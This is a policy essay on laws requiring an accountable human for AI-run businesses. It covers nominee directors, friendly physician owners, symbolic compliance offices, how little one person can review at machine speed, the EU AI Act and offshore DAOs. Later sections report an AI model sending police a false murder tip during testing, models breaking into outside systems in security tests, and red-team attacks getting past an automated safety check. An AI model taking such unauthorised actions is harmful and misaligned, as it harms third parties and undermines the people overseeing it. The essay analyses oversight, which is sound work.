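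Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Let *x* be what a person spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of harm at that level of care, and *L* the size of the harm. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But a person who owns only *y*, which is less than *L*, has to pay at most *y*, so they minimise *x + p(x)y* and spend too little on care. Shavell showed that such people also take up dangerous activities too readily and buy too little insurance, because much of it would protect their victims rather than themselves.

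A rule that excuses anyone who took reasonable care works somewhat better, because a person can then avoid all liability by spending a fixed amount on care. Even this rule fails if the person owns so little that paying the occasional judgment is cheaper than taking care.

Suppose a nominee is paid to lend their name to 200 firms, and properly supervising each firm costs $2,000 a year and cuts its chance of a penalty from 0.5% to 0.1%. If each penalty reflects $2 million of harm, supervising all 200 firms costs $400,000 and prevents $1.6 million of expected harm. But it lowers the nominee's own expected loss by only $45,000, so the nominee doesn't supervise them properly.

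Legislators could limit how many firms one person can front, ban a nominee from the role after a penalty, or send some nominees to prison. The table shows how each rule changes the nominee's reasons to supervise. It assumes that a banned nominee loses five years of fees, that one penalty in ten leads to prison, and that the nominee would pay $10 million to avoid prison.

| Rule | Firms per nominee | Yearly cost of supervising them | Expected loss that supervision avoids |
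|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | 200 | $400,000 | $45,000 |
| Fines, with a cap of five firms | 5 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Fines and a five-year ban | 200 | $400,000 | $2.3 million |
| Fines and a five-year ban, with the cap | 5 | $10,000 | $4,400 |
| Fines and possible prison | 200 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Fines and possible prison, with the cap | 5 | $10,000 | $22,000 |

A cap on how many firms each nominee can serve barely helps on its own. It would force the 200 firms to find 40 nominees instead of one, but each nominee would still earn $25,000 a year for an expected loss of about $2,500. India has a cap of this kind, which generally stops anyone from being a director of more than 20 companies. The best argument for a cap is that it gives nominees time to learn what each business does, but it doesn't give them a reason to learn it.

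The cap on clients even weakens the ban. A nominee with 200 clients would supervise them to protect a valuable business, perhaps by hiring staff. A nominee with five clients would lose $125,000 in fees over five years, which is too little to justify the work. A ban also can't keep people from trying the job, because at worst it returns them to the position they were in before they took it, and they have already spent the fees they earned.

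A legislature could instead require the nominee to set aside money in advance, called a bond, and forfeit it if the firm incurs a penalty. Supervising a firm costs the nominee $2,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a penalty by 0.4 percentage points, so it would be worth the money only if the bond exceeded $500,000 per firm. Few people have that much. An insurer that provided the bond would have a reason to inspect the business and charge more for a careless one, which might protect the public better than the nominee does. But the law would then be relying on the insurer, and honest founders whom no insurer would cover could not start a company.

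Prison is the most reliable deterrent because a poor person can lose as many years as a rich one. In the example, it also raises the expected cost of fronting 200 firms to about $1 million, which is roughly what the job pays, and many people would therefore refuse the job. Courts sometimes imprison inattentive directors. In *Abdul Ghani bin Tahir v Public Prosecutor* (2017), Singapore's High Court upheld a short prison sentence for a resident director who had failed to supervise a company that received stolen money.

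The threat of prison works only on someone prosecutors can find and a court can convict. Prosecutors may be unable to reach a nominee in another country, and a nominee who never had authority may have a defence under American law on responsible corporate officers. A cap combined with a real risk of prison looks better than any of these rules alone, provided the statute also gives the named person the power to stop the agent.

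### Physicians who own clinics on paper

American medicine offers the closest real test of a law that puts a particular kind of human in charge of a business. Under the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine and require physicians to own all or most of a medical practice. The doctrine is meant to stop owners who care about profit from overruling doctors who are treating patients. Because a physician has years of training and could lose a medical licence, the rule starts with a much better candidate than a stranger paid to lend a name.

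Investors now routinely get around it. An investor who wants to control a clinic sets up a management company and finds a physician willing to own the practice. The practice signs a long contract with the management company, which supplies the premises, equipment, billing and office staff for a fee that can take most of the profit.

The physician also signs an agreement to transfer the shares, often for a token price, to another physician chosen by the management company. The transfer happens if the physician tries to end the contract or, in some versions, whenever the company wishes. Lawyers call this physician a "friendly" owner, and the agreement keeps the owner compliant because one who refuses the company's wishes soon loses the shares. One physician may own practices in several states on paper without treating patients in most of them.

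Some of these arrangements are legitimate. Small practices often want somebody else to handle billing, and some physician owners do run their clinics. But legitimate and sham arrangements look much the same from the outside, because the register lists a licensed physician either way.

Oregon responded in June 2025 with Senate Bill 951, which regulates the relationship between a medical practice and the company that manages it. With some exceptions, the law bars a management company and the people who own or work for it from holding most of the shares in a practice it serves, or from acting as the practice's directors or officers. It also forbids the company to control the practice in fact through decisions that affect care, such as hiring and firing clinicians or setting clinical policies and the time clinicians may spend with a patient. The law limits the use of the share agreements to particular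 events, such as the physician losing a licence, so a management company can no longer replace an owner for disobedience.

Existing arrangements have until 2029 to comply, and hospitals are exempt, so nobody yet knows how well the law works. Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. For example, a management company that holds the clinic's lease and has lent it money can get much of what it wants without choosing the clinic's owner.

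Oregon's approach would suit AI-operated businesses better than a rule about names. A statute could void any agreement that lets the owner, or the firm that supplies the AI agent, replace the accountable human for refusing an instruction. It could also reserve certain decisions for that human, such as which products the agent may sell, how much it may spend and whether it keeps running. Choosing which decisions to reserve is difficult. If there are too many, the human delays everything and the company looks for ways to avoid asking, but a list that is too short may leave out the decisions that matter most.

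### How employers shaped anti-discrimination law

Friendly physicians know what they have agreed to, but a company can also create an office with no real function without deceiving anyone. American employers did this when they tried to comply with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade them to discriminate but gave them little guidance on how to comply. They opened equal opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as protection against lawsuits, and within a couple of decades most large employers had them.

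Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, traced what happened when those employers went to court. Their lawyers pointed to the policies and procedures as evidence of good faith. Judges saw the same measures in case after case and began to regard them as signs of a law-abiding employer. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control. It goes further than decoupling, because the office changes what courts think obeying the law means.

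Suppose a woman sues because her manager passed her over for promotion, and the company replies that it has an equal opportunity office. A judge would be deferring to the structure by reasoning that a company with such an office probably doesn't discriminate, without asking how many complaints the office had upheld or whether managers ever listened to it.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how common this was in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The study distinguished between judges who merely mentioned a structure, those who treated it as relevant, and those who inferred compliance from it without examining whether it worked. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the organisation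 that nobody could observe directly.

Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such structures. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so a simple preference for business can't explain it.

These studies can't show that the losing plaintiffs deserved to win. An employer with a working complaints office may discriminate less, and it may settle its weakest cases before a judge writes an opinion. The sample ends in 1999, but it is a random selection of opinions covering 35 years, which makes it far better evidence than a few notorious cases. Employers' good behaviour alone also can't easily explain why judges grew more deferential, because the judges weren't checking for it.

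### What courts would accept as an accountable human

A law requiring every AI-operated business to have a human "with real control" would be about as vague as the Civil Rights Act was. Companies would need to know how to comply by the day it took effect, so others would offer them ways to do it. Law firms would draft an appointment letter, a trade association would publish a model oversight policy, a training company would offer an afternoon course with a certificate, and a software firm would sell a dashboard with a button marked "reviewed". Insurers might ask for all of these, and everyone involved could be acting in good faith.

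Then a phone charger burns down a flat, and the tenant sues. The shop's lawyer produces the letter, the policy, the certificate and a record of twelve months of clicks on the button. The judge can't easily tell whether the named person had any influence on the agent, but can see that this shop has everything other shops have. The case would meet both conditions under which Edelman and her colleagues found the most deference, since a tenant suing a company usually has little clout and control over an AI agent is hard to observe.

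Delaware's courts faced a similar question about directors in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. The state's Supreme Court dismissed the case because the bank had a reporting system, even though the system had failed. The decision is defensible, since directors can't guarantee that every employee will follow procedure. But it also gives careful companies a reason to make sure that a system exists.

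The same court was stricter in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit brought after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had handled the matter. The court let the suit proceed because the board itself had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. Judges can therefore look past a company's paperwork when the risk is obvious and the gap in oversight is large. This would be harder if Blue Bell's board had held quarterly food safety meetings but nobody had asked questions at them.

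Legislators could make deference less likely by providing in statute that appointment letters, certificates and approval logs create no presumption that a person controlled the business. The statute could instead call for evidence that is hard to fake, such as an occasion when the person overruled the agent and the agent complied, or the result of a test with planted bad orders. Companies would learn to produce that evidence too, but a firm that regularly stages a real shutdown has at least shown that somebody can shut the agent down.

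### When a symbolic office gains power

The strongest counterargument is that a position created for show can come to have a real function, as DiMaggio and Powell expected. Edelman also accepted that a structure could be both symbolic and useful. A law that produced thousands of weak accountable humans might therefore be a start, because some of them would begin asking questions nobody had expected them to ask.

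Accountability that exists only on paper can become real. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where official accountability had meant little in the classroom until a new principal began to enforce it. She monitored teachers closely and insisted on the rules, and the teachers, who were used to deciding for themselves, experienced the change as turmoil. The formal rules had given her something to enforce. But unlike a nominee with 200 clients, she worked in the building every day and had authority over the staff.

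European data protection law tries to give a potentially symbolic office some independence from the start. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The organisation must not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. An accountable human with the same protection could refuse an unsafe product without being dismissed for it. However, the data protection officer only advises, and the law allows an outside contractor to fill the post for several organisations at once. A market in outsourced officers has grown as a result.

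## Whether one person can supervise a business that runs at machine speed

An AI agent can make decisions far faster than anyone can read them, so the accountable human may fail to supervise it even if she is honest, understands the business, and has a working stop button that she is willing to use. Whether she succeeds depends mostly on what the company asks her to look at.

### Ninety-six decisions out of ten thousand

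If the phone charger shop grew into a large online retailer, its agent might make 10,000 decisions a day about prices, stock and complaints. If the accountable human worked eight hours a day and spent five minutes on each decision, she could review 96 of them, or just under 1%. Reviewing them all at that pace would take about 104 people. To review them all herself, she would have to spend less than three seconds on each.

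Now suppose the agent has begun to handle some reports of an overheating charger by sending the customer another of the same model and closing the complaint. It does this in one decision in 2,000, or about five a day. The chance that the 96 decisions she reviews in a day include none of these cases is 0.9995^96, or about 95%, so she sees at least one on about 5% of days. Over 30 days she reviews 2,880 decisions, and her chance of seeing at least one case rises to 1 − 0.9995^2,880, or about 76%.

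That may be good enough for a badly priced candle, but it is much too slow for a charger that can start a fire. On average, she sees the first case after about three weeks, by which time around 100 customers have received a dangerous replacement. Sampling is even weaker against a harmful act that happens only once, such as sending the company's savings to a fraudster. She has about a 1% chance of picking that decision, and by then the money has gone.

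The calculation assumes that her sample is random and that she recognises every harmful decision she reads. If the agent chooses what to show her, or she looks only at the largest orders, she might never see a complaint about a $15 charger. A targeted sample can work better than a random one if she knows where to look. Suppose 500 decisions a day concern complaints about heat, and all five harmful ones are among them. If she reads 96 of those 500 at random, she will find at least one harmful decision on about two days in three. But targeting doesn't help her find a harmful practice that nobody has thought to look for.

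A pattern of wrongly closed complaints is hard to recognize because a single one looks like an ordinary mistake. If the supervisor needs to see two cases before she suspects a pattern, her chance of noticing it within 30 days falls from 76% to about 42%.

### How well people check AI systems

Governments relied on human review of algorithms well before AI agents could run shops. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. He found that they were based on the assumption that people could do the job, while the evidence suggested that people could not. He also thought the policies did some harm, because a human reviewer made a faulty algorithm look safe. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight worked before they adopted an algorithm.

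People checking an algorithm can go wrong in more than one way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, while judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations for a while and then drifted back to their earlier habits. In both cases the software only gave advice, and nothing happened until a person acted. An AI agent acts by itself, so a reviewer who does nothing in effect approves what it does.

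Recent attempts to make checking easier have had limited success. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers with help from an AI system that they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that giving them useful help is hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants using an existing display, which listed and summarised the agent's steps, missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. For an accountable human, this could be worse than no improvement, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

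Better agents may also make the reviewer's job harder. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes design workshops in which participants were told that organisations use AI systems only for tasks the systems do very well, so errors are rare and difficult to detect.

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared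 after 50 or more requests.

If the retailer's supervisor recognised only 13.6% of harmful decisions, her chance of noticing the charger practice within 30 days would fall from 76% to about 18%. If she recognised only 5% of them, her chance would be about 7%. She reads 96 decisions a day, so she would spend nearly half of each day past the point where the testers did worst.

These figures may understate how well she would do. The testers had little to lose because they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, and they were deciding on commands one at a time, probably much faster than one every five minutes. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had made the automated check its default. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most oversight experiments for using artificial checking tasks, as this one did.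 But a careful owner who did three times as well as the testers' 13.6% would still miss most of what she was looking for.

### How approval becomes a habit

Records of ordinary use also support this. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic, but this proves little by itself because most of the commands are harmless. The settings people choose are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

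Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the loss of attention that constant requests cause.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic data summarised by jc-aiwiki. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the change may just be people setting up the product the way they like it.

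Watching for trouble is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, because the agent typically works for about 45 seconds at a time and the user is often still at the keyboard. It would work less well for a retailer whose agent answers complaints all night.

Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently read the plans. The retailer's supervisor would probably be more useful deciding how the agent should handle complaints about heat than approving 96 replies to customers.

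### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and its developer, Anthropic, did not notice for ten weeks. Anthropic had set the small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the website contained no description of the killer. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

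Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company admitted, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that these rules "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic found the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it to Philadelphia police, and told the police nine days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic said this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026). The company shut down the testing process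 responsible and turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and the news reports.

This was a test, not a business, and nobody was supposed to approve each action. It is still a discouraging example for a law that relies on one supervisor, because Anthropic has teams who study how its models misbehave, while the founder of a small AI-operated business might first hear about such a tip from the police.

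Looking back through an agent's records is also a huge job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts after four earlier incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading 96 of these a day, 250 days a year, would need about 383 years. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

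### The European Union's duty to assign overseers

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that took effect in stages from 2024, already requires competent human supervisors for high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" to oversee it, and must give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system, stop using it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Another article requires the developer to design the system so that people can understand its limits and stop it.

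The Act covers authority, information and competence better than Delaware's draft or the Argentine bills. It sets no limit on how many decisions one overseer may be responsible for, and no standard for how many errors an overseer should be able to catch. The retailer's supervisor could have excellent training and full authority and still see less than 1% of what her agent did. The Act's fines fall on the organisation, not the overseer, so it gives the overseer little of the personal stake that an accountable human should have.

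The duty applies to particular uses of AI, not to whole businesses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists the high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and serving as a safety component in transport or robotic surgery. If Luna, the AI shop manager, had hired its staff in Europe, the company would have needed an overseer for the hiring once the duty applied, but not for ordering stock or answering complaints. An AI agent could therefore run most of a European retailer without anyone having this duty.

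Companies also have more time to prepare than they expected. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

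Nobody knows yet whether the duty will improve supervision, but early signs suggest that some of the accountability is for show. When companies have to show that they have assigned competent overseers, their teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

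### Supervision that needs less attention

Supervisors do not have to read every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three positions a supervisor can take. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop watches and deals with exceptions, and someone over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall results. The retailer makes 10,000 decisions a day, so its supervisor can be in the loop for only a few of them. For the rest, she has to rely on rules, and on other people or software to bring problems to her.

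**Spending limits** need almost no attention once they are in place. If the agent can spend at most $500 an order and $20,000 a day, the company knows the most it can lose overnight. It needs both limits, because with only the first, the agent could place 100 orders of $400. The limits must also be kept outside the agent, as they were in Andon Labs' vending trial, so that the agent can't raise them. The human decides how much the company can afford to lose, and on what. But spending limits don't stop harmful acts that cost nothing, such as sending the false murder tip. A company can forbid some of these acts altogether, though somebody has to think of each one in advance. For instance, Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants that done has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

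**Approval for large or irreversible acts** directs the supervisor's time to decisions where a mistake would be hardest to undo. If 12 acts a day need approval, she can spend 15 minutes deciding whether each goes ahead and still have most of the day left. The hard part is defining which acts need approval. Size is easy to measure, but an irreversible act can look trivial, such as submitting a form on a police website. A retailer could add safety complaints and any message to a public authority to the checkpoints in Singapore's framework. Each addition makes sense on its own, but a list that produces 200 requests a day would bring back approval fatigue.

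**Alerts** bring unusual decisions to a person while there is still time to act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check, built after the company's security incidents, that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. When the check detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The human decides whether the alarm is real and what has to change before the agent continues.

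False alarms limit how much one person can supervise. Suppose the retailer's check catches 89% of harmful decisions, the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's check caught. It would flag four or five of the five harmful decisions each day. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, it would produce another 100 alerts, more than the supervisor could read in a day. At 0.2%, there would be about 20 false alarms, and she could deal with all the alerts in about two hours. But a less sensitive check usually misses more real harm, so choosing how sensitive to make it is one of her more important decisions.

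**Independent audits** can test whether the supervisor is effective. An outside auditor might plant 20 bad decisions among the 2,880 she reviews in a month. If she catches three, she recognises about 15% of bad decisions, and her chance of noticing the charger practice in a month is closer to 19% than 76%. The auditor can also compare the agent's reports with bank statements and ask customers what happened to their complaints, so that the audit doesn't rely on the agent's own account. The human decides what to do about the results, including whether the agent should keep running. Green's argument is a reason to hold the first audit before the business opens. Later audits always come after some of the harm has happened, so they can't replace alerts.

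**AI tools** are the only measure here that can read all 10,000 decisions. In the tester experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had let through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the check may not explain the whole gap. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

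However, an average like 89% could hide a serious weakness. If the checking software does not classify a second faulty charger as harmful, it will miss all five cases every day the practice continues. This is more likely if the checker and the agent run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. The human therefore has to decide what counts as harm, test the checker with examples of it, and choose which decisions are too important to leave to software. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

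With all of these measures in place, the supervisor might spend three hours a day on the 12 large or irreversible decisions, two hours on alerts, two hours reading 24 decisions chosen at random, and an hour on limits and audit results. The random reading is her main protection against harm that nobody anticipated, but at 24 decisions a day it has only about a 30% chance of including a case of the charger practice within a month. She could read more decisions if she spent less time on approvals.

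If the business doubled in size, the approvals and alerts would take ten hours, leaving her no time for anything else. A statute that required a single accountable human, whatever the size of the firm, would then make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she never had time to see. The statute could instead require the company to slow its agent down or add supervisors whenever an audit found that supervisors were missing too many of the planted errors.

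## Forming the company somewhere else

A rule that makes a company slow down its AI agent or hire more supervisors gives it a reason to register in a place without that rule. Moving gains the company little if governments can still require an accountable human in the countries where it sells. Whether they can do so depends mostly on how they word the requirement and whether the business needs anything physical in the country.

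### How a foreign company does business

Suppose the founder of the phone charger shop forms the company in the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific republic, and sells to customers in Ohio. Doing business there involves up to three steps:

1. Ohio's courts recognise the company. They accept that it exists, that it can make contracts and sue, and that its owners have limited liability, although Ohio had no part in creating it.
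2. The law of the Marshall Islands governs the company's internal affairs, such as who may manage it, who votes, and what duties its managers owe its owners. Without this rule, a company trading in 50 states might have to satisfy 50 sets of rules about its board.
3. If the company has a lasting presence in Ohio, such as a warehouse, it registers there as a foreign company and appoints a registered agent. A company that only posts chargers to Ohio from elsewhere generally doesn't need to register.

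The penalty for skipping the third step is usually mild. An unregistered company may owe back fees and a fine, and it can't sue in the state's courts until it registers, but its contracts remain valid.

A founder who forms the company abroad avoids Ohio's rules about who may run a company. Ohio's other laws still apply to what the company does in the state, including its rules about what a company may sell. If a charger it sold burns down a flat in Cleveland, the tenant can usually sue in Ohio. The state can also collect sales tax from a seller with no premises there, which the Supreme Court has allowed since *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018).

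### Which human requirements can follow the company

A state law requiring every company to have a human director would normally bind only companies formed in that state, because it governs their internal affairs. But a state can bind sellers from anywhere by regulating sales there. It could, for example, ban the sale of electrical goods unless the seller names a person who can withdraw them from sale. Many American states already regulate medicine sales this way, requiring mail-order pharmacies in other states to register and name the pharmacist in charge.

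A state would have more difficulty keeping out a Delaware AIC altogether. Under the uniform LLC act, a state can't use differences in the law of a company's home state as grounds for refusing to register it, although a legislature could change its own version of the act. The Constitution also limits how far states can shut out businesses that sell across state lines. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever the pigs were raised. Utah might similarly be able to require an AIC to name a responsible human before selling there, if it required the same of local sellers.

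European Union members have less freedom to regulate companies formed in other member states. The Netherlands once set a minimum capital requirement for foreign-registered companies that did nearly all their business there, and made directors personally liable if their company didn't meet it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against these rules in *Inspire Art* (2003). So if one member state allowed AI-run companies, the others might struggle to require those companies to have a human director.

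Companies from outside the EU have less protection. In 2008 Germany's highest civil court treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a partnership, whose members are liable for its debts. A German court could do the same to a Marshall Islands company managed from Berlin. If an AI agent managed the company, the court would first have to decide where it was managed from, which could be the founder's home, the data centre or no particular place.

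### What the Marshall Islands and Wyoming require of people

Both places let founders register a DAO as a kind of LLC. A DAO's software rules are smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, usually on a blockchain (a shared public record). A founder could write a smart contract that carries out an AI agent's decisions, though the agent itself is not a smart contract.

The Marshall Islands has decades of experience registering shipping companies for foreigners. Mondaq's *Exploring the Marshall Islands DAO LLC* describes the country's ambition to become the leading home for DAOs as well. The country's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* lets founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, in which the smart contract is the manager. Members owe one another little more than good faith unless the founders decide otherwise.

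The Act still requires some human involvement. When the company forms and every year afterwards, it must report the name, birth date, address, passport number and cryptocurrency wallets of anyone with at least 25% of the ownership or votes. If nobody meets that threshold, it must report whoever actually controls it. The registrar can also dissolve a DAO that is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person".

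Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of companies that copy themselves to escape regulators begins in the Marshall Islands, but this clause of the Act would let the registrar there dissolve a DAO that had no human in control. The clause is weak because the Act doesn't define control or require the human to supervise anything. A founder who owned every share and never looked at the business would probably satisfy it, and a nominee might too.

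Wyoming passed a similar law in 2021, the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, which originally let a smart contract manage a company by itself. *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) gave management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts, and required every smart contract to be changeable. It also added a clause on human control like the one in the Marshall Islands, under which any interested party, which might include an unpaid supplier, can ask a court to dissolve a DAO that no human controls.

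Wyoming's DAO rules don't require a company to tell the state which human controls it, so a supplier might find it hard to prove that no human does. Still, Wyoming tightened its rules while it was competing for these companies. Its 2021 law also protects its register from weaker ones by forbidding the secretary of state to register DAOs formed elsewhere.

Wyoming has a newer legal form for nonprofit groups. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), such a group needs at least 100 members, and a court judgment against the group does not by itself bind its members. The document authorising somebody to transfer the group's land can identify that person by their position alone, without a name. One founder with an AI agent would need to find 99 other members to use this form, and couldn't take the profits.

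### Suing an organisation with no address

Some software-run organisations don't register anywhere. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued one in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*.

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran software that let people borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 it handed control to what became Ooki DAO, whose members held tokens that let them vote on changes to the software. Trading and fees continued as before. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the handover to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

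The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 but said it could find no physical address or publicly identifiable person to accept the papers, according to Proskauer, a law firm. It submitted the papers through the help chat box on Ooki DAO's website and posted a notice in the online forum. The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022) reported that Judge William Orrick ruled this counted as delivery. He confirmed the ruling that December after hearing objections from several cryptocurrency groups. He also said the CFTC could choose to sue the organisation rather than its token holders, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022).

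Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under the commodities statute. The court had jurisdiction because Ooki DAO offered its software to Americans, token holders voted from the United States, and the founders promoted it there. Judge Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and banned further violations. He also ordered the website removed because that might be the only way to make the ban effective.

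Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) quotes a CFTC statement that called the decision a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law by using a DAO. The case shows that a regulator can sue an organisation that has no human on record. But the judge heard no defence from Ooki DAO itself. Collecting a fine from an anonymous group's cryptocurrency is also difficult, and removing a website doesn't remove smart contracts from a blockchain.

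The people behind the organisation faced more legal risk than the software. The founders and bZeroX had settled with the CFTC for $250,000 on the day it sued. In a separate case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost money in a hack sued token holders. The judge let them argue that the holders were general partners, each personally liable for the organisation's debts. An investor who had voted on a few software updates could therefore be sued for the users' losses.

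Owners register companies largely to avoid this kind of liability, which gives a government some bargaining power. It could recognise a foreign company's limited liability only if the company had an accountable human. Pagano's bill in Argentina uses a similar penalty for companies that leave the post vacant. An American state would have to change its own law first, because under the uniform act, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its owners' liability.

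### The race to weaker rules

Some founders register their companies abroad to avoid requirements at home. After the EU's Court of Justice let them register in any member state, many entrepreneurs from other member states set up British companies. *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (Becht, Mayer and Wagner, 2008) found that minimum capital rules and set-up costs at home were the main reasons. Germany required €25,000 of capital for its standard private company, but in 2008 it introduced a version that needed only €1. If founders began registering abroad to avoid hiring an accountable human, their home governments might weaken that requirement too.

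Countries have competed to register ships for much longer, so shipping offers evidence of where such competition leads. A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, generally has exclusive authority over it at sea, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Cracks Down on Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026). A company's place of formation has similar authority over its internal affairs. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships. In the 1920s, American owners moved some passenger liners to Panama's registry so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. The ten largest open registries now hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, and Liberia alone has 18.1%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

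Not all open registries have become lax. Liberia is on the white lists of the two main groups of port inspectors, which cover Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. This is probably because ships have to enter port, where local inspectors can board a ship under any flag and detain it if it is unsafe. Inspectors check ships from badly performing registries more often, so a registry that ignores safety causes its customers delays and extra expense.

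### The designated person ashore

Shipping also has an international rule that requires every company, whatever flag its ships fly, to have a safety officer on land who can take problems to top management. Britain pushed for this after the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. Other countries resisted until a fire killed 158 people on another ferry in 1990, according to AFCAN, the French ship captains' association.

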